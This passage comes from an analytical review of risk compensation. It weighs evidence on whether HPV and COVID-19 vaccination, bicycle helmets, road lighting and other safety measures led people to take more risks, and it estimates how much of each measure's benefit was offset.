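| Heterosexual girls in British Columbia | 2003 | 2008 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
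| Had ever had sex | 21.3% | 20.6% | 18.3% |
| Used a condom the last time they had sex (sexually active girls only) | 65.6% | 63.3% | 68.9% |

Among sexually active girls, the share who first had sex before age 14 also fell between 2008 and 2013, and the share with three or more partners in the past year did not clearly change. Pregnancies were less common in 2013 than in 2003.

These figures are evidence against a large increase in risky sex, but they cannot isolate the vaccine's effect. Sexual risk-taking had been falling in British Columbia since before 2003, and teenagers in the United States were also having less sex. British Columbia's decline might have been slightly faster without vaccination. The province also taught pupils about the vaccine when it introduced the programme, which may have helped them understand that it does not prevent other infections. The survey has an advantage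 over Ontario's health records because girls answered direct questions about sex and condoms.

Some American states passed laws to encourage HPV vaccination and others did not, which allows another comparison. In a press release, the American Academy of Pediatrics (2018) described a study of adolescents' sexual behaviour in 16 states with such laws and 25 without. A lack of difference between these states would be weak evidence that the vaccine leaves behaviour unchanged, because the laws had little effect on how many girls received it. *Association of state legislation of human papillomavirus*, which used insurance claims, found only limited evidence that the laws raised vaccination. Rubin and Ross (2016), in *State legislation linked to increase in HPV vaccination in teenage girls*, summarise a study in which HPV-specific laws changed coverage by between −6 and 7 percentage points.

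Suppose a law raised vaccination by seven percentage points, and every newly vaccinated girl became 20% more likely to have sex. If these girls were otherwise like the rest, the number of girls having sex in the state would rise by only 1.4%. A survey could easily miss a change that small. State laws on HPV vaccination are therefore a much weaker test than Ontario's programme, which raised vaccination by about 50 percentage points.

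### What size of effect the results rule out

A result that is not statistically significant may not rule out a large effect. The upper end of the margin of error is the largest increase reasonably compatible with the data.

| Outcome and comparison | Best estimate | Largest increase within the margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Tests, diagnoses or contraceptive advice, American health plan | +29% | +80% |
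| STIs, American insurance claims | +5% | +38% |
| Pregnancy or STI, vaccinated girls in Ontario | −4% | +14% |
| Pregnancy only, vaccinated girls in Ontario | −1% | +23% |
| Pregnancy or STI, all eligible girls in Ontario | −1% | +6% |

The Ontario data are therefore good evidence against an increase in pregnancies among vaccinated girls of more than about a quarter, or about nine extra pregnancies per 1,000 girls. All of these studies could have missed an increase of 5% or 10%. The estimate in the last row has the narrowest margin, but it averages any effect over all eligible girls, about half of whom did not complete the vaccine course.

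Even the largest increase in pregnancies compatible with the Ontario data would imply only a small offset share for cervical cancer. Henschke, Bergman and colleagues found in *Effects of human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccination programmes* (2025) that people vaccinated by 16 had an 80% lower risk of cervical cancer. This figure already includes the effect of any change in behaviour. If vaccinated girls had 23% more exposure to HPV, and cancer risk rose in proportion, the reduction without that extra exposure would have been about 84%, so the offset share would be less than 5%.

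HPV vaccination does not protect against pregnancy or other STIs, so there is no offset share for them, as with PrEP and gonorrhoea. Any increase in them due to vaccination would be entirely added harm, and a parent could reasonably care about it even if the vaccine kept almost all of its protection against cancer.

### Reviews and evidence on boys

Two systematic reviews published in 2016 found no good evidence that HPV vaccination leads to riskier sex. One covered 20 studies with 521,879 participants, and the other covered 21 studies with 527,475 participants in 12 countries. Both noted that some studies found safer behaviour among vaccinated women.

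The agreement between these studies is weaker evidence than their number suggests. The Ontario cohort and the American insurance data supply about 90% of the participants in the first review. Most of the other studies were small surveys, many of which measured vaccination and sexual behaviour at the same time and so could not establish which came first. The second review rated the methods of all but one of its studies as moderate or weak. If self-selection makes vaccinated women look more careful in many surveys, more surveys of the same kind will not remove the bias.

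The 2025 review by Henschke and colleagues is far larger, with 225 studies of HPV vaccination programmes, but only six of them address sexual activity. It concludes, with moderate certainty, that vaccination probably does not increase sexual activity or STIs. One of the six studies has exactly as many participants as the Ontario cohort, and the insurance study appears to account for nearly all the girls in another group. The newer review therefore agrees with the earlier conclusion but adds little new evidence on behaviour.

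All six studies covered only girls or women, as did all 20 in the first of the 2016 reviews. The United States has recommended routine vaccination for boys since 2011, but researchers have studied boys' behaviour much less than girls'. In *HPV vaccination has not increased sexual activity*, Brouwer, Delinger and colleagues (2019) analysed questionnaires from young men and women in Michigan. They found that vaccinated participants were no more sexually active than unvaccinated ones and had not started having sex earlier.

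Boys might respond differently because they cannot get cervical cancer and may see the vaccine mainly as protection for future partners, which would give them less reason to feel safer. A single American cohort is too little evidence to tell whether they do. Boys' vaccination programmes with a birth-date cut-off could provide a test as strong as Ontario's.

### Vaccinated women and cervical screening

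A vaccinated woman could also compensate by skipping cervical screening. In a Pap test, long the usual screening method, a laboratory examines cervical cells for changes that could lead to cancer. Vaccinated women still need screening because the original vaccine did not cover the HPV types that cause about 30% of cervical cancers.

Skipping screening could cancel much more of the vaccine's benefit than a modest change in sexual behaviour could. Suppose screening prevents 75% of cervical cancers, vaccination prevents 80%, and the two work independently. Of 100 women who would otherwise get cancer, 25 would still get it with screening alone and five with both. If vaccinated women stopped going for screening, 20 would get it. Vaccination would then have prevented five more cancers than screening alone, instead of 20 more, an offset share of 75%.

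Early Australian evidence seemed to show this happening. Budd, Brotherton and colleagues (2014), in *Cervical screening rates for women vaccinated against human papillomavirus*, linked vaccination and screening records for women aged 20 to 29 in Victoria. In 2010 and 2011, vaccinated women were significantly less likely to attend screening than unvaccinated women.

The difference may have come from how the researchers matched the records. They linked the two registers mainly by name, and acknowledged that they had probably counted some screened, vaccinated women as unvaccinated. Suppose that 50 of 100 vaccinated women and 50 of 100 unvaccinated women attend screening. If the match fails for ten of the vaccinated women who attended, the records will show 40 vaccinated and 60 unvaccinated women at screening, even though both groups attended at the same rate.

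The researchers repeated the analysis for the whole country in 2018. They reported in *The value of data linkage depends on the quality of the data* (Budd, Powierski and colleagues, 2020) that adding records from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, changed the findings. National figures published in 2019 showed the opposite of what the first study had found. Screening participation among women aged 25 to 29 was at least 10% lower for unvaccinated women than for vaccinated women, according to Cancer Council Australia's *New data shows young unvaccinated women also more likely to miss cervical screening* (2019).

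The later Australian figures do not prove that vaccination encourages screening, because women who accept one form of preventive care are more likely to accept another. This tendency could hide a smaller number of women who skip screening because they feel protected.

Moghtaderi and Dor (2016), in *Immunization and Moral Hazard*, used a regression discontinuity design based on the age limit in American vaccination recommendations. They found no sign that vaccination led women to skip Pap tests. Vaccinated women were more likely to have one in the short run, possibly because vaccination had made them more aware of the benefits of screening. Any such effect may fade, so the result is weaker evidence about whether women will keep attending screening over the decades in which cervical cancer can develop.

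## COVID-19 vaccination and protective behaviour

Risk compensation was more likely after COVID-19 vaccination than after HPV vaccination. Few girls had been avoiding sex for fear of HPV, but in 2020 people all over the world were keeping away from friends and family because of COVID-19. They knew when they received the vaccine, and distancing was unpleasant enough that most of them wanted to stop. *Do people reduce compliance with COVID-19 guidelines following vaccination?* (Wright, Steptoe and colleagues, 2021) cites a British survey from early December 2020 in which 40% of respondents said that after vaccination they would follow government guidelines less or not at all.

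### Precautions against ticks

The Lyme disease study that Brewer drew on in discussing HPV vaccination included only 42 vaccinated people among its 705 participants. For *Risk Compensation and Vaccination*, Brewer, Cuite and colleagues (2007) interviewed adults in the north-eastern United States when the Lyme vaccine went on sale in spring 1999, and again 18 months later. The vaccinated people came to wear light-coloured clothes less often, and they also cut back on tick repellent more than others did, although the repellent result met only a looser standard of statistical significance. They had started out more careful, and after cutting back they still took both precautions at least as often as unvaccinated people.

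Brewer and colleagues call this pattern regression, in which vaccinated people drift back towards everyone else's habits. They consider it much less serious than disinhibition, in which vaccinated people take more risks than unvaccinated people do. But an offset share includes regression, because it compares vaccinated people with how they would have behaved without the vaccine. The Lyme vaccine was about 80% effective. If a vaccinated woman gave up habits that had halved her exposure to ticks, her exposure would double and the offset share would be 25%. Some of the decline may be a statistical effect, because people who are unusually careful at one interview tend to be closer to average at the next.

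The risk researcher Baruch Fischhoff asked in Infection Control Today what was wrong with getting more benefit at the same risk. This is a good defence of relaxing precautions after a Lyme vaccine, since people do not catch Lyme disease from one another, but it is weaker for COVID-19, because a vaccinated person who mixes more can infect others.

### Three reasons to relax

A vaccinated person may go out more because she feels protected, which is risk compensation. She may also go out more because official guidance allows it for vaccinated people, or because infections have fallen and going out has become safer for everyone. In many countries, vaccination, the change in guidance and the fall in infections all happened within a few months in 2021, so a simple before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects.

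Comparing people in the same place at the same time largely removes the effect of infection rates and of rules that apply to everyone. Comparing people on either side of a birth-date cut-off, like Ontario's for the HPV vaccine, also removes most self-selection. Neither comparison removes the effect of guidance meant only for vaccinated people.

### British studies

Wright and colleagues followed 22,460 British adults every month from October 2020 to March 2021. They matched people who reported vaccination in January with similar people who reported it in February or were still waiting. The comparisons included 1,294 to 7,596 people, and none showed a significant difference after vaccination in social distancing or in following official recommendations generally.

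The British government had not exempted vaccinated people from any rules, so guidance is unlikely to have affected this comparison. However, a strict lockdown left people few opportunities to relax their precautions, and the volunteers were more compliant than the general population.

Buckell, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *COVID-19 vaccination, risk-compensatory behaviours, and contacts in the UK*, compared the behaviour of 161,309 adults aged 18 to 64 before and after their first vaccine dose. They used a random sample of households and followed people until September 2021, after most restrictions had ended. Before vaccination, the chance of having physical contact with a child from another household was rising by 4.8 percentage points every 100 days, and afterwards it rose by 4.7 points. Visits, commuting and other kinds of contact also showed no lasting increase linked to vaccination.

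Reported physical contact with adults rose briefly around the first dose, probably because some people counted the injection itself. But only 36% reported any physical contact that week, so many people either left out the appointment or under-reported their contacts.

Buckell and colleagues also studied 7,626 unvaccinated adults who lived with an older or chronically ill person and might have been staying at home to protect that person. After the vulnerable household members received the vaccine, contact with children may have increased, but little else changed.

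### Birth-date cut-offs in three countries

In South Korea, people born in 1961 could get their first dose from 7 June 2021, and people born in 1962 from 26 July. *Risk Compensation after COVID-19 Vaccination* (Hwang, Hwang and colleagues, 2023) compared people born just before and just after this cut-off, using card records for 394,930 people, airline records for 33,613 and a telephone survey of 3,018. In July, the vaccination rate was 66 percentage points higher in the older group, but neither in-person card purchases nor flights showed a clear increase.

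Hwang and colleagues conclude that eligibility raised card use by at most 1.57%, or about 2.4% per newly vaccinated person. Card records do not depend on memory or honesty, but they miss visits to friends' homes. The survey covered such visits but was less precise. It found that 18% of the younger group had taken part in a social activity without a mask. The share was about 4 percentage points higher in the older group, with a margin of error from 2 points lower to 10 points higher.

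South Korea let fully vaccinated people attend larger gatherings and avoid some quarantines. Few people in either group had received two doses by July, so these waivers hardly affected the first comparison. Second doses later put the older group up to 44 percentage points ahead in full vaccination and let them use the waivers, but card use still did not rise. Most other rules still applied to everyone, and Hwang and colleagues think strong social pressure to follow them explains the result.

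Japan gave people born before April 1957 priority for COVID-19 vaccination. Chen, Nakanishi and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the causal effects of COVID-19 vaccination*, used a July 2021 survey of 12,067 people, though each comparison included only those born within a few years of the cut-off. Being born before the cut-off raised the chance of having had two doses by 47 percentage points. None of the 14 behaviours examined changed significantly. Mask wearing was already almost universal, so it had much more room to fall than to rise, but the margin of error rules out a fall of more than 6 points. Avoidance of crowded places fell by an estimated 5 points, but this result was much less precise, with a margin of error from a 17-point fall to a 5-point rise.

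In *Effect of the COVID-19 vaccine on preventive behaviors*, Yamamura, Kosaka and colleagues (2022) followed the same Japanese people for 18 months. Chen and colleagues report that these people stayed at home more after vaccination, and washed their hands and wore masks as often as before. Yamamura and colleagues credit informal social norms, since Japan did not enforce these precautions.

*The Ex-Ante Moral Hazard Effects of COVID-19 Vaccines* (Agrawal, Sood and Whaley, 2022) used repeated surveys of about 9,500 adults in the United States. By March 2021, 52% of people aged 65 to 69 had received a dose, compared with 24% of those aged 60 to 64, because most states had made the older group eligible first. Mask wearing and avoidance of crowds and restaurants did not change significantly at age 65, and hand washing rose by about 4 points.

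Agrawal and colleagues also compared age groups that became eligible at different times in different states. In a simple comparison, vaccinated people were 11.5 percentage points more likely to wear a mask. This difference disappeared when they used eligibility as an instrument for vaccination, which suggests that careful people got vaccinated sooner. Averaged over the whole period, vaccination had no clear effect on any of the four precautions.

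Only one of the 12 estimates was significant. Mask wearing was 13.6 points lower among people surveyed more than eight weeks after vaccination. With 12 estimates, this result may be due to chance. It could also be a delayed response, since habits take time to change. But on 13 May 2021 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention told fully vaccinated people that they no longer needed masks in most places, and the surveys continued until July, so many of the people who had been vaccinated longest answered after the guidance changed.

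Vaccination lowered people's estimates of their risk of dying from an infection by about 61%, but did not clearly change how likely they thought they were to be infected. People who wanted to avoid catching or spreading the virus therefore still had a reason to take precautions.

### Studies that found more contact

The largest increase comes from a survey of 29,292 adults in 16 European countries between December 2020 and September 2021. *The influence of COVID-19 risk perception and vaccination status* (Wambua, Loedy and colleagues, 2023) found that vaccinated people reported 1.31 times as many contacts as unvaccinated people. The researchers adjusted for age, health risk and the strictness of each country's restrictions, but not for the date or the infection rate. Most people were vaccinated in spring or summer, when infections were falling in much of Europe, so seasonal changes could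 explain part of the difference. Even vaccinated people had only about 2.9 contacts a day, compared with 13.4 in a survey of eight European countries before the pandemic.

*Tracking Changes in Mobility Before and After the First SARS-CoV-2 Vaccination* used phone location data for 249 adults in England and Wales. Their median daily travel distance rose 11%, from 9.05 km before the first dose to 10.08 km afterwards. All of them had received the vaccine, and England was easing its lockdown that spring, so the increase might have happened without vaccination. Chen and colleagues cite another study from England and Wales in which non-essential shopping and contacts outside the household rose after vaccination.

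*Bias assessment of a test-negative design study of COVID-19 vaccine effectiveness* found that 5.2% of 8,518 people reported mixing more after their first dose, as did 15.6% of 6,952 people after their second. They may have mixed more because a lockdown was ending rather than because they had been vaccinated. People who reported mixing more after their first dose were no more likely to have caught COVID-19, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a 24% increase in the odds.

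*Protective Behaviors Against COVID-19 by Individual Vaccination Status in 12 Countries* (Goldszmidt, Petherick and colleagues, 2021) compared the precautions reported by people who had received no doses, one dose or two. Hwang and colleagues cite the study as evidence that fully vaccinated people were less likely to keep their distance, but Chen and colleagues list it among those that found no association.

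*COVID-19 vaccination and changes in preventive behaviours* found that physical distancing in Switzerland declined during the 2021 vaccination campaign, with no clear difference in the rate of decline between vaccinated people and others.

The available reviews do little to settle the disagreement. In *Does COVID-19 vaccination affect risk perception and adherence to preventive behaviors?*, Sorrentino, Fiorilla and colleagues (2025) reviewed ten studies, four of which included only vaccinated people. They pooled scores for perceived risk, which averaged 70.3% of the maximum among vaccinated people and 70.8% among unvaccinated people. They suggest that risk compensation may explain the similarity, but similar levels of perceived risk are weak evidence about behaviour. Their search required the phrase "risk perception", and the review includes none of the birth-date studies.

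### When guidance permits relaxation

Officials gave vaccinated people inconsistent advice. The World Health Organization recommended continued precautions because vaccinated people could still catch and transmit the virus, according to *Reduction of Precautionary Behaviour following Vaccination against COVID-19*. Buckell and colleagues note that the Dutch health minister suggested people could go partying one day after a single dose of the Janssen vaccine. Anyone who followed that advice would have mixed with others before the vaccine had time to work.

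If a vaccinated person stops wearing a mask, some of the vaccine's benefit may be lost, whether she stops because officials say she can or because she feels safer. But if she is following official advice, her behaviour is not good evidence that people seek out risk when they feel protected, because officials could have given different advice. Similarly, if a restaurant requires a vaccine pass, vaccination makes it easier to eat there even for someone whose sense of danger has not changed.

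In studies of whole populations, it is especially hard to tell whether people change their behaviour because they feel safer or because guidance or infection rates have changed. Buckell and colleagues found that people in England and Scotland had more contact with others as vaccination spread through their region, but that their own vaccination made little difference to this. The estimated share of workers who went out to work rose from 18% to 62%. The chance of physical contact with someone over 70 rose from almost zero to between 10% and 15%.

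Buckell and colleagues interpret this as risk compensation in response to population-level vaccination. They adjusted for regional trends over time, but acknowledge that people may have been following guidance that changed as vaccination increased. Their model estimated that 43% of workers commuted by public transport before vaccination began and 7% at the end, although the survey average was 11%. The 43% estimate is hard to believe, which suggests that the model did not fully separate the effect of vaccination from other changes.

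If vaccination makes unvaccinated people relax their precautions too, comparing them with vaccinated people will understate the total response. In the American data, Agrawal and colleagues found almost no link between the share of a state's adults who were eligible for vaccination and the precautions individuals took.

### Waning protection and harm to others

A vaccine may prevent severe illness better than it prevents transmission, and both kinds of protection can wane. Suppose a vaccine initially cuts a woman's risk of severe illness by 90%, and halves the number of people she infects, if her contacts stay the same. Months later, these reductions have shrunk to 75% and 20%. After vaccination she has 30% more contacts, about the difference that Wambua and colleagues found, and she continues to have this many as her protection wanes.

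If a person has 30% more contacts, her own risk of infection rises by 30%. The number of people she infects rises by 69% (1.3 × 1.3 = 1.69), because she is 30% more likely to catch the virus and, if she does, has 30% more people to pass it to.

| Harm | Change with the same contacts | Change with 30% more contacts | Offset share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her severe illness, soon after vaccination | −90% | −87% | 3% |
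| Infections she causes, soon after vaccination | −50% | −16% | 69% |
| Her severe illness, after waning | −75% | −68% | 10% |
| Infections she causes, after waning | −20% | +35% | 276% |

She keeps most of her own protection, but once the vaccine does less to stop her infecting others, she infects more people than if she had stayed unvaccinated and kept her old habits. These figures are assumptions, and they overstate the harm if the people she meets also have some protection. Even without a vaccine, she might eventually have had more contacts as people grew tired of restrictions.

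For the same reason, a blinded trial can overstate a vaccine's benefit in ordinary use. *Natural direct effects of vaccines and post-vaccination behaviour* (2026) accepts that risk compensation may not be widespread, but argues that studies of vaccine effectiveness should estimate the vaccine's own effect separately from the effect of changes in behaviour. Hwang and colleagues cite a simulation in which exposure to the virus had to rise 3.2-fold to halve the benefit of a highly effective vaccine. None of the studies of contacts or travel found an increase close to that.

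The studies with the best comparison groups ended by autumn 2021, so they cannot show whether people became more careful as their protection waned. Sorrentino and colleagues describe an Egyptian study in which medical students who had received boosters took more precautions than those with fewer doses. But careful students may have been more likely to get a booster.

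## How often compensation is large and what the large cases share

Riskier behaviour has cancelled the whole benefit of a safety measure in only a few of the cases studied, and the evidence for those few is mostly weak. Bicycle helmets, street lights, railway crossings and painted crossings widen the comparison because people can see them and respond immediately.

### Bicycle helmets

Crikey reports that a review by Olivier and Creighton of 40 studies with 64,000 injured cyclists found that helmet wearers had 51% lower odds of a head injury and 65% lower odds of a fatal one. Opponents of helmet laws often argue that cyclists ride less carefully when they wear a helmet, but a cyclist would have to crash almost three times as often to offset the 65% reduction.

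*Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 23 studies of whether helmet wearers take more risks. Eighteen did not support risk compensation, three had mixed results and two supported it. In ten of the studies, helmet wearers behaved more safely than other cyclists, for example by breaking fewer traffic rules.

Self-selection could hide some compensation in this count, because most of the studies compared people who choose to wear helmets with people who don't. Only three studies recorded how the same cyclists rode with and without a helmet. In two of them, both in Oslo, regular helmet wearers rode more slowly without one, while people who seldom wore a helmet rode at the same speed either way. The third study also found no change among people who did not routinely wear helmets, even after they had time to get used to one.

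Esmaeilikia and colleagues treat all three studies as evidence against risk compensation, because slowing down without a helmet does not prove that people speed up when they first put one on. They are right about new wearers, whom a helmet law would affect most. But regular wearers did ride faster with a helmet than without, and an offset share depends on that difference.

The two supportive studies came from the same laboratory, and neither measured how helmet wearers cycle. In one, drivers left less room when they overtook a researcher who was wearing a helmet. In the other, *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking* (Gamble and Walker, 2016), people wore an eye tracker mounted on either a helmet or a baseball cap. Those wearing the helmet took more risks on a laboratory task in which it could not protect them.

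A law in New South Wales is a better test because it raised helmet wearing among people aged 16 and over from 25% to 77%. Cyclists obeyed traffic rules slightly more often afterwards, though they could still have ridden faster. In a review of helmet laws, Høye calls the evidence on behavioural adaptation mixed. A large offset looks unlikely, but a small one is possible.

### Lights, sight lines and painted crossings

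Drivers respond more clearly to changes that help them see. Vrolix describes a Norwegian study that recorded the speeds of about 274,000 vehicles before and after engineers installed road lighting. With the lighting, drivers went faster on straights and bends and said they were less alert. The researchers concluded that these changes offset only part of the lighting's safety benefit. In other studies, new lighting cut injury accidents in the dark by 28% on average, which already includes the effect of any riskier driving.

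Ward and Wilde improved the view along the track at one unguarded railway crossing. Drivers then approached faster, which used up the extra margin of safety, while drivers at an untreated crossing did not change their behavior. The offset appears complete, but only in the safety margin at a single site, where accidents are too rare to confirm it.

Later research partly supports Evans's example of marked pedestrian crossings. A study of 1,000 marked and 1,000 unmarked crossings in 30 American cities found no difference in pedestrian crashes on two-lane roads. On wider roads with more than 10,000 vehicles a day, pedestrians were at greater risk on the marked crossings. Pedestrians may stop looking once the first car has stopped for them, and then walk in front of a car in the next lane. But if the markings make the first driver more likely to stop, the same crash could happen even when pedestrians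 are as careful as before.

A measure can also backfire without making people feel safer. In Israel, engineers made green traffic lights flash for the last two or three seconds to warn drivers that the light was about to change, and crashes increased. Some drivers apparently used the warning to speed up and get through the junction.

### The cases compared

In the table, "net" means that the measured effect already includes any change in behaviour. The last column rates the evidence on compensation, not the evidence that the measure works.

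| Case | Direct effect | Observed change in behaviour | Approximate offset share | Who bore any added risk | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American car standards, 1960s | 10–20% fewer occupant deaths | Not measured directly | Estimates from 0% to 100% | Occupants, pedestrians, cyclists | Weak |
| Seat belt laws | About 45% lower risk of death per wearer | Little or none | Probably well below 50% | Occupants, pedestrians, cyclists | Fairly strong against a full offset |
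| Anti-lock brakes, Munich taxis | 10–15% fewer severe crashes (forecast) | Faster driving, sharper turns | About 100% | Occupants and other road users | Good on behaviour, weak on the share |
| Airbags | About 20% fewer injuries | No clear change | Too imprecise to say | Occupants and other road users | Weak |
| Driver assistance | Unknown | Less attention in small experiments | Unknown, but below 100% overall | Occupants and other road users | Moderate |
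| NASCAR | Unknown | More wrecks | Partial, perhaps up to a third | Drivers, pit crews, spectators | Moderate |
| Formula One, 1963–1973 | Unknown | Inferred from casualties | About 100% | Drivers | Weak |
| Bicycle helmets | 51% lower odds of head injury | No consistent change | Probably small | Cyclists | Moderate |
| Road lighting, Norway | Unknown | Faster, less alert driving | Partial | All road users | Moderate |
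| Clearer view at a railway crossing | Unknown | Faster approach | About 100% of the safety margin | Car occupants | Weak |
| Marked pedestrian crossings | Unknown | Possibly less careful crossing | Possibly above 100% on busy, wide roads | Pedestrians | Moderate on harm, weak on its cause |
| Circumcision | 50–60% less HIV (net) | More sexual contacts in one trial | Below 10% | The men and their partners | Strong |
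| PrEP | Over 90% less HIV with daily use | Much less condom use | Up to about 13% with consistent use | Users and partners, mainly through other STIs | Moderate |
| HPV vaccination | 80% less cervical cancer (net) | No clear change | Probably below 5% | Nobody detectably | Fairly strong for girls |
| COVID-19 vaccination | High against severe illness, lower against spread | Little or none in the best studies | Probably small for the user's own illness | People the user meets | Moderate, mostly from 2021 |
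| Face masks | Uncertain | Less time at home, no less hand washing | Unknown | Wearers and people nearby | Mixed |

Six of the 16 cases show no detectable offset: seat belt laws, airbags, helmets, circumcision, HPV vaccination and COVID-19 vaccination. Circumcision is borderline, because the Orange Farm trial found more sexual contacts but most other studies found little change. Three cases show a partial offset: NASCAR, road lighting and PrEP. In four, the offset may equal or exceed the benefit: the Munich taxis, Formula One, the railway crossing and marked pedestrian crossings. The evidence on car standards, driver assistance and masks is too unclear to classify.

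The evidence for little or no offset is stronger than the evidence for complete offset. Large randomised trials of circumcision and Ontario's birth-date comparison for HPV vaccination found little or no offset. The findings of complete offset come from one taxi company, a few racing drivers and one railway crossing. The evidence on pedestrian crossings is more extensive, but it cannot show that careless pedestrians caused the extra crashes.

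### Why the count is not a base rate

The table probably makes large offsets look more common than they are, because researchers tend to look for compensation where they already suspect it. Aschenbrenner and Biehl studied Munich's taxis to test Wilde's theory, and Janssen studied Dutch drivers because their country's belt law had saved fewer lives than expected. Few researchers would run such a study on stronger door locks, so the table probably contains too many measures that people notice. Its four complete offsets in 16 cases therefore do not mean that a new safety measure has a one-in-four chance of achieving nothing.

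Striking results also attract attention, even when they are wrong. *Risk compensation and bicycle helmets* (Radun, Radun and colleagues, 2018) traced the influence of a Bordeaux study that filmed people riding borrowed bicycles. Men rode at 19.2 km/h with a helmet and 16.8 km/h without, and the study attributed the difference to risk compensation. But it had not recorded how fast the men rode before they had helmets. Faster riders may have been more likely to wear helmets, or men may have worn them mainly on longer, faster trips. Of 20 publications that cited the study, 15 treated it as evidence of risk compensation. Two members of Radun's team had made the same mistake in an earlier report.

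Small studies can miss compensation, as the American experiment with 12 commuters may have done. They can also make compensation look complete if they include too few crashes to detect a modest benefit, as the Munich taxi study did.

Overestimating a device's direct effect causes a similar error. af Wahlberg and Dorn (2024) argue that researchers have overestimated how many crashes electronic stability control prevents. Suppose engineers expect a device to cut crashes by 30%, and crashes fall by 15%. The offset share appears to be 50%, but if the device could only have prevented 15% of crashes, the true share is zero.

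In Janssen's computer task, people who were not told that the risk had fallen took about 200 rounds to adjust, so a short study would have missed their response.

The count would also change if the cases were divided differently, for example if all motor racing were one case or if American commuters with anti-lock brakes had their own row.

### Hedlund's four conditions

Hedlund proposed four conditions for judging whether people are likely to compensate for a safety measure. As Vrolix explains them, people must notice the measure, and it must affect them, physically or by making them feel safer. They must also have a reason to take more risk, and be free to do so. If any condition fails, Hedlund expected people not to compensate.

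Several cases fit this pattern. Drivers could not notice an energy-absorbing steering column. Few girls had been worried about HPV, so the vaccine did little to make them feel safer about sex. During Britain's lockdown, vaccinated people had little freedom to relax their precautions. All four conditions held for racing drivers, Munich's taxi drivers and men who started PrEP, and all three groups took more risks. Gamble and Walker's experiment is the closest to an exception, because the people who took more risks thought they were wearing an eye tracker, not protective equipment.

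But Hedlund's conditions do not predict how much people will compensate. They are more useful for ruling out compensation. Newly circumcised men in Kisumu knew they had had the operation, most believed that it protected them, and they were free to stop using condoms. Their risk scores still fell about as much as those of men waiting for surgery. Drivers also notice their seat belts, can save time by speeding and are often free to do so, yet belt laws produced little detectable change.

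They are also easy to apply with hindsight. Researchers seldom measure in advance how strong a reason drivers have to speed up, so if belted drivers do not speed up, one can always say they had no strong reason to.

Vrolix also reviews Elvik, who lists six factors, some of which overlap with Hedlund's. One is that people compensate more for measures that prevent accidents than for measures that reduce the harm accidents cause. The evidence from ordinary roads fits this fairly well. Drivers responded to better lighting, better sight lines and, in some studies, better brakes, but showed little response to belts or airbags. In the chapter that Science Serving Society reproduces, Evans suggests that death on any one trip is too unlikely to influence most drivers, and that the prospect of a $20 fine affects their speed more.

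Racing does not fit this pattern, because drivers had more wrecks after organisers introduced neck restraints and softer walls, which make a wreck less harmful but do not prevent one. The distinction also does not explain the HIV results, because circumcision and PrEP both make infection less likely, but only PrEP was followed by a clear fall in condom use.

### Competition and fear

Competition gives people a strong reason to use added safety to go faster or earn more, as it did for racing drivers and some sex workers on PrEP. Taxi drivers may also earn more if they finish trips sooner. But competition cannot explain why ordinary Norwegians drove faster under street lights, or why gay men in Sydney used condoms less. It also doesn't seem to have led NASCAR drivers to offset the whole safety gain.

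Fear explains more of the cases. If danger has been holding people back, a measure that reduces it frees them to do what they already wanted. Elvik similarly argues that drivers who have slowed down because a road is narrow will tend to speed up when engineers widen it. Drivers had been slowing down at the railway crossing because they could not see the track, and many gay men had been using condoms because of HIV. In contrast, few girls had been avoiding sex for fear of HPV. Men in Malawi greatly overestimated the risk of HIV but still used condoms in only about 11% of sex acts, so they had little condom use to give up after circumcision.

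People also become more careful when danger increases, which supports the same explanation. Evans describes army lorry drivers who left longer gaps as they grew tired during 11-hour shifts. He also found that a driver in a crash between two small cars was 2.35 times as likely to be killed or seriously injured as one in a crash between two large cars. Yet crashes between two small cars caused 30% fewer casualties than crashes between two large ones, relative to the number of cars registered. Small-car drivers therefore seem to have crashed much less often, though the adjustment for drivers' ages may not have removed every difference between the two groups.

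COVID-19 vaccination is the hardest case for this explanation. Fear of the virus had changed daily life enormously, but the best studies found that vaccinated people hardly relaxed their precautions. Rules, social pressure and concern for other people had also kept them at home, and a person's own vaccination did little to remove these. The amount of compensation may therefore depend on how much of people's caution comes from the particular danger that a measure reduces. This judgement was made after the results were known. A proper test would assess people's fear before a measure was introduced and use it to predict their response.

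### A large change in behaviour or a large offset

The fall in condom use after PrEP is probably the largest change in behaviour in the table, but the offset share for HIV is small because the drug is very effective. A small change in behaviour can cancel the benefit of anti-lock brakes. If they prevent 10% to 15% of severe crashes, drivers lose that benefit by crashing 11% to 18% more often. Anyone who looked only at behaviour would probably conclude that PrEP users had lost more of their protection than the taxi drivers had.

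A measure's benefit is therefore easiest to offset completely when its direct effect is small. Competition and fear may help predict how much behaviour will change, but researchers cannot calculate the share of the benefit that is offset without also knowing how much protection the measure provides.

An offset share calculated only for users also leaves out harm to people the measure does not protect. A driver who approaches a railway crossing too fast mainly endangers the people in the car. But riskier racing endangers pit crews and spectators, and a PrEP user can pass gonorrhoea to a partner. Even a small change in users' behaviour can leave these other people worse off, even when users become much safer.

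### Why reviewers disagree

Mantzari, Rubin and Marteau argued in *Is risk compensation threatening public health in the covid-19 pandemic?* (2020) that the idea of risk compensation endangers public health more than the behaviour does. Early in the pandemic, the World Health Organization had warned that wearing medical masks unnecessarily could create "a false sense of security". Mantzari and colleagues worried that such warnings would delay useful measures. They cited reviews of helmets, circumcision, PrEP and HPV vaccination, none of which found evidence of compensation. They also found six randomised trials of masks, in homes, student residences and pilgrims' tents. People assigned masks did not wash their hands less often than others, and in two trials they reported washing them more.

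This evidence rules out less than Mantzari and colleagues suggest. Handwashing takes little effort, so people had little reason to stop. Distancing was a much greater sacrifice, and the mask reviews included no studies that measured it. For PrEP, Mantzari and colleagues preferred a review of randomised trials to one of observational studies because trials are less prone to bias, but most PrEP trials were blinded and so could not detect compensation. An expert reaction published by the Science Media Centre also cited anti-lock brakes as a case where riskier driving seemed to have cancelled the benefit.

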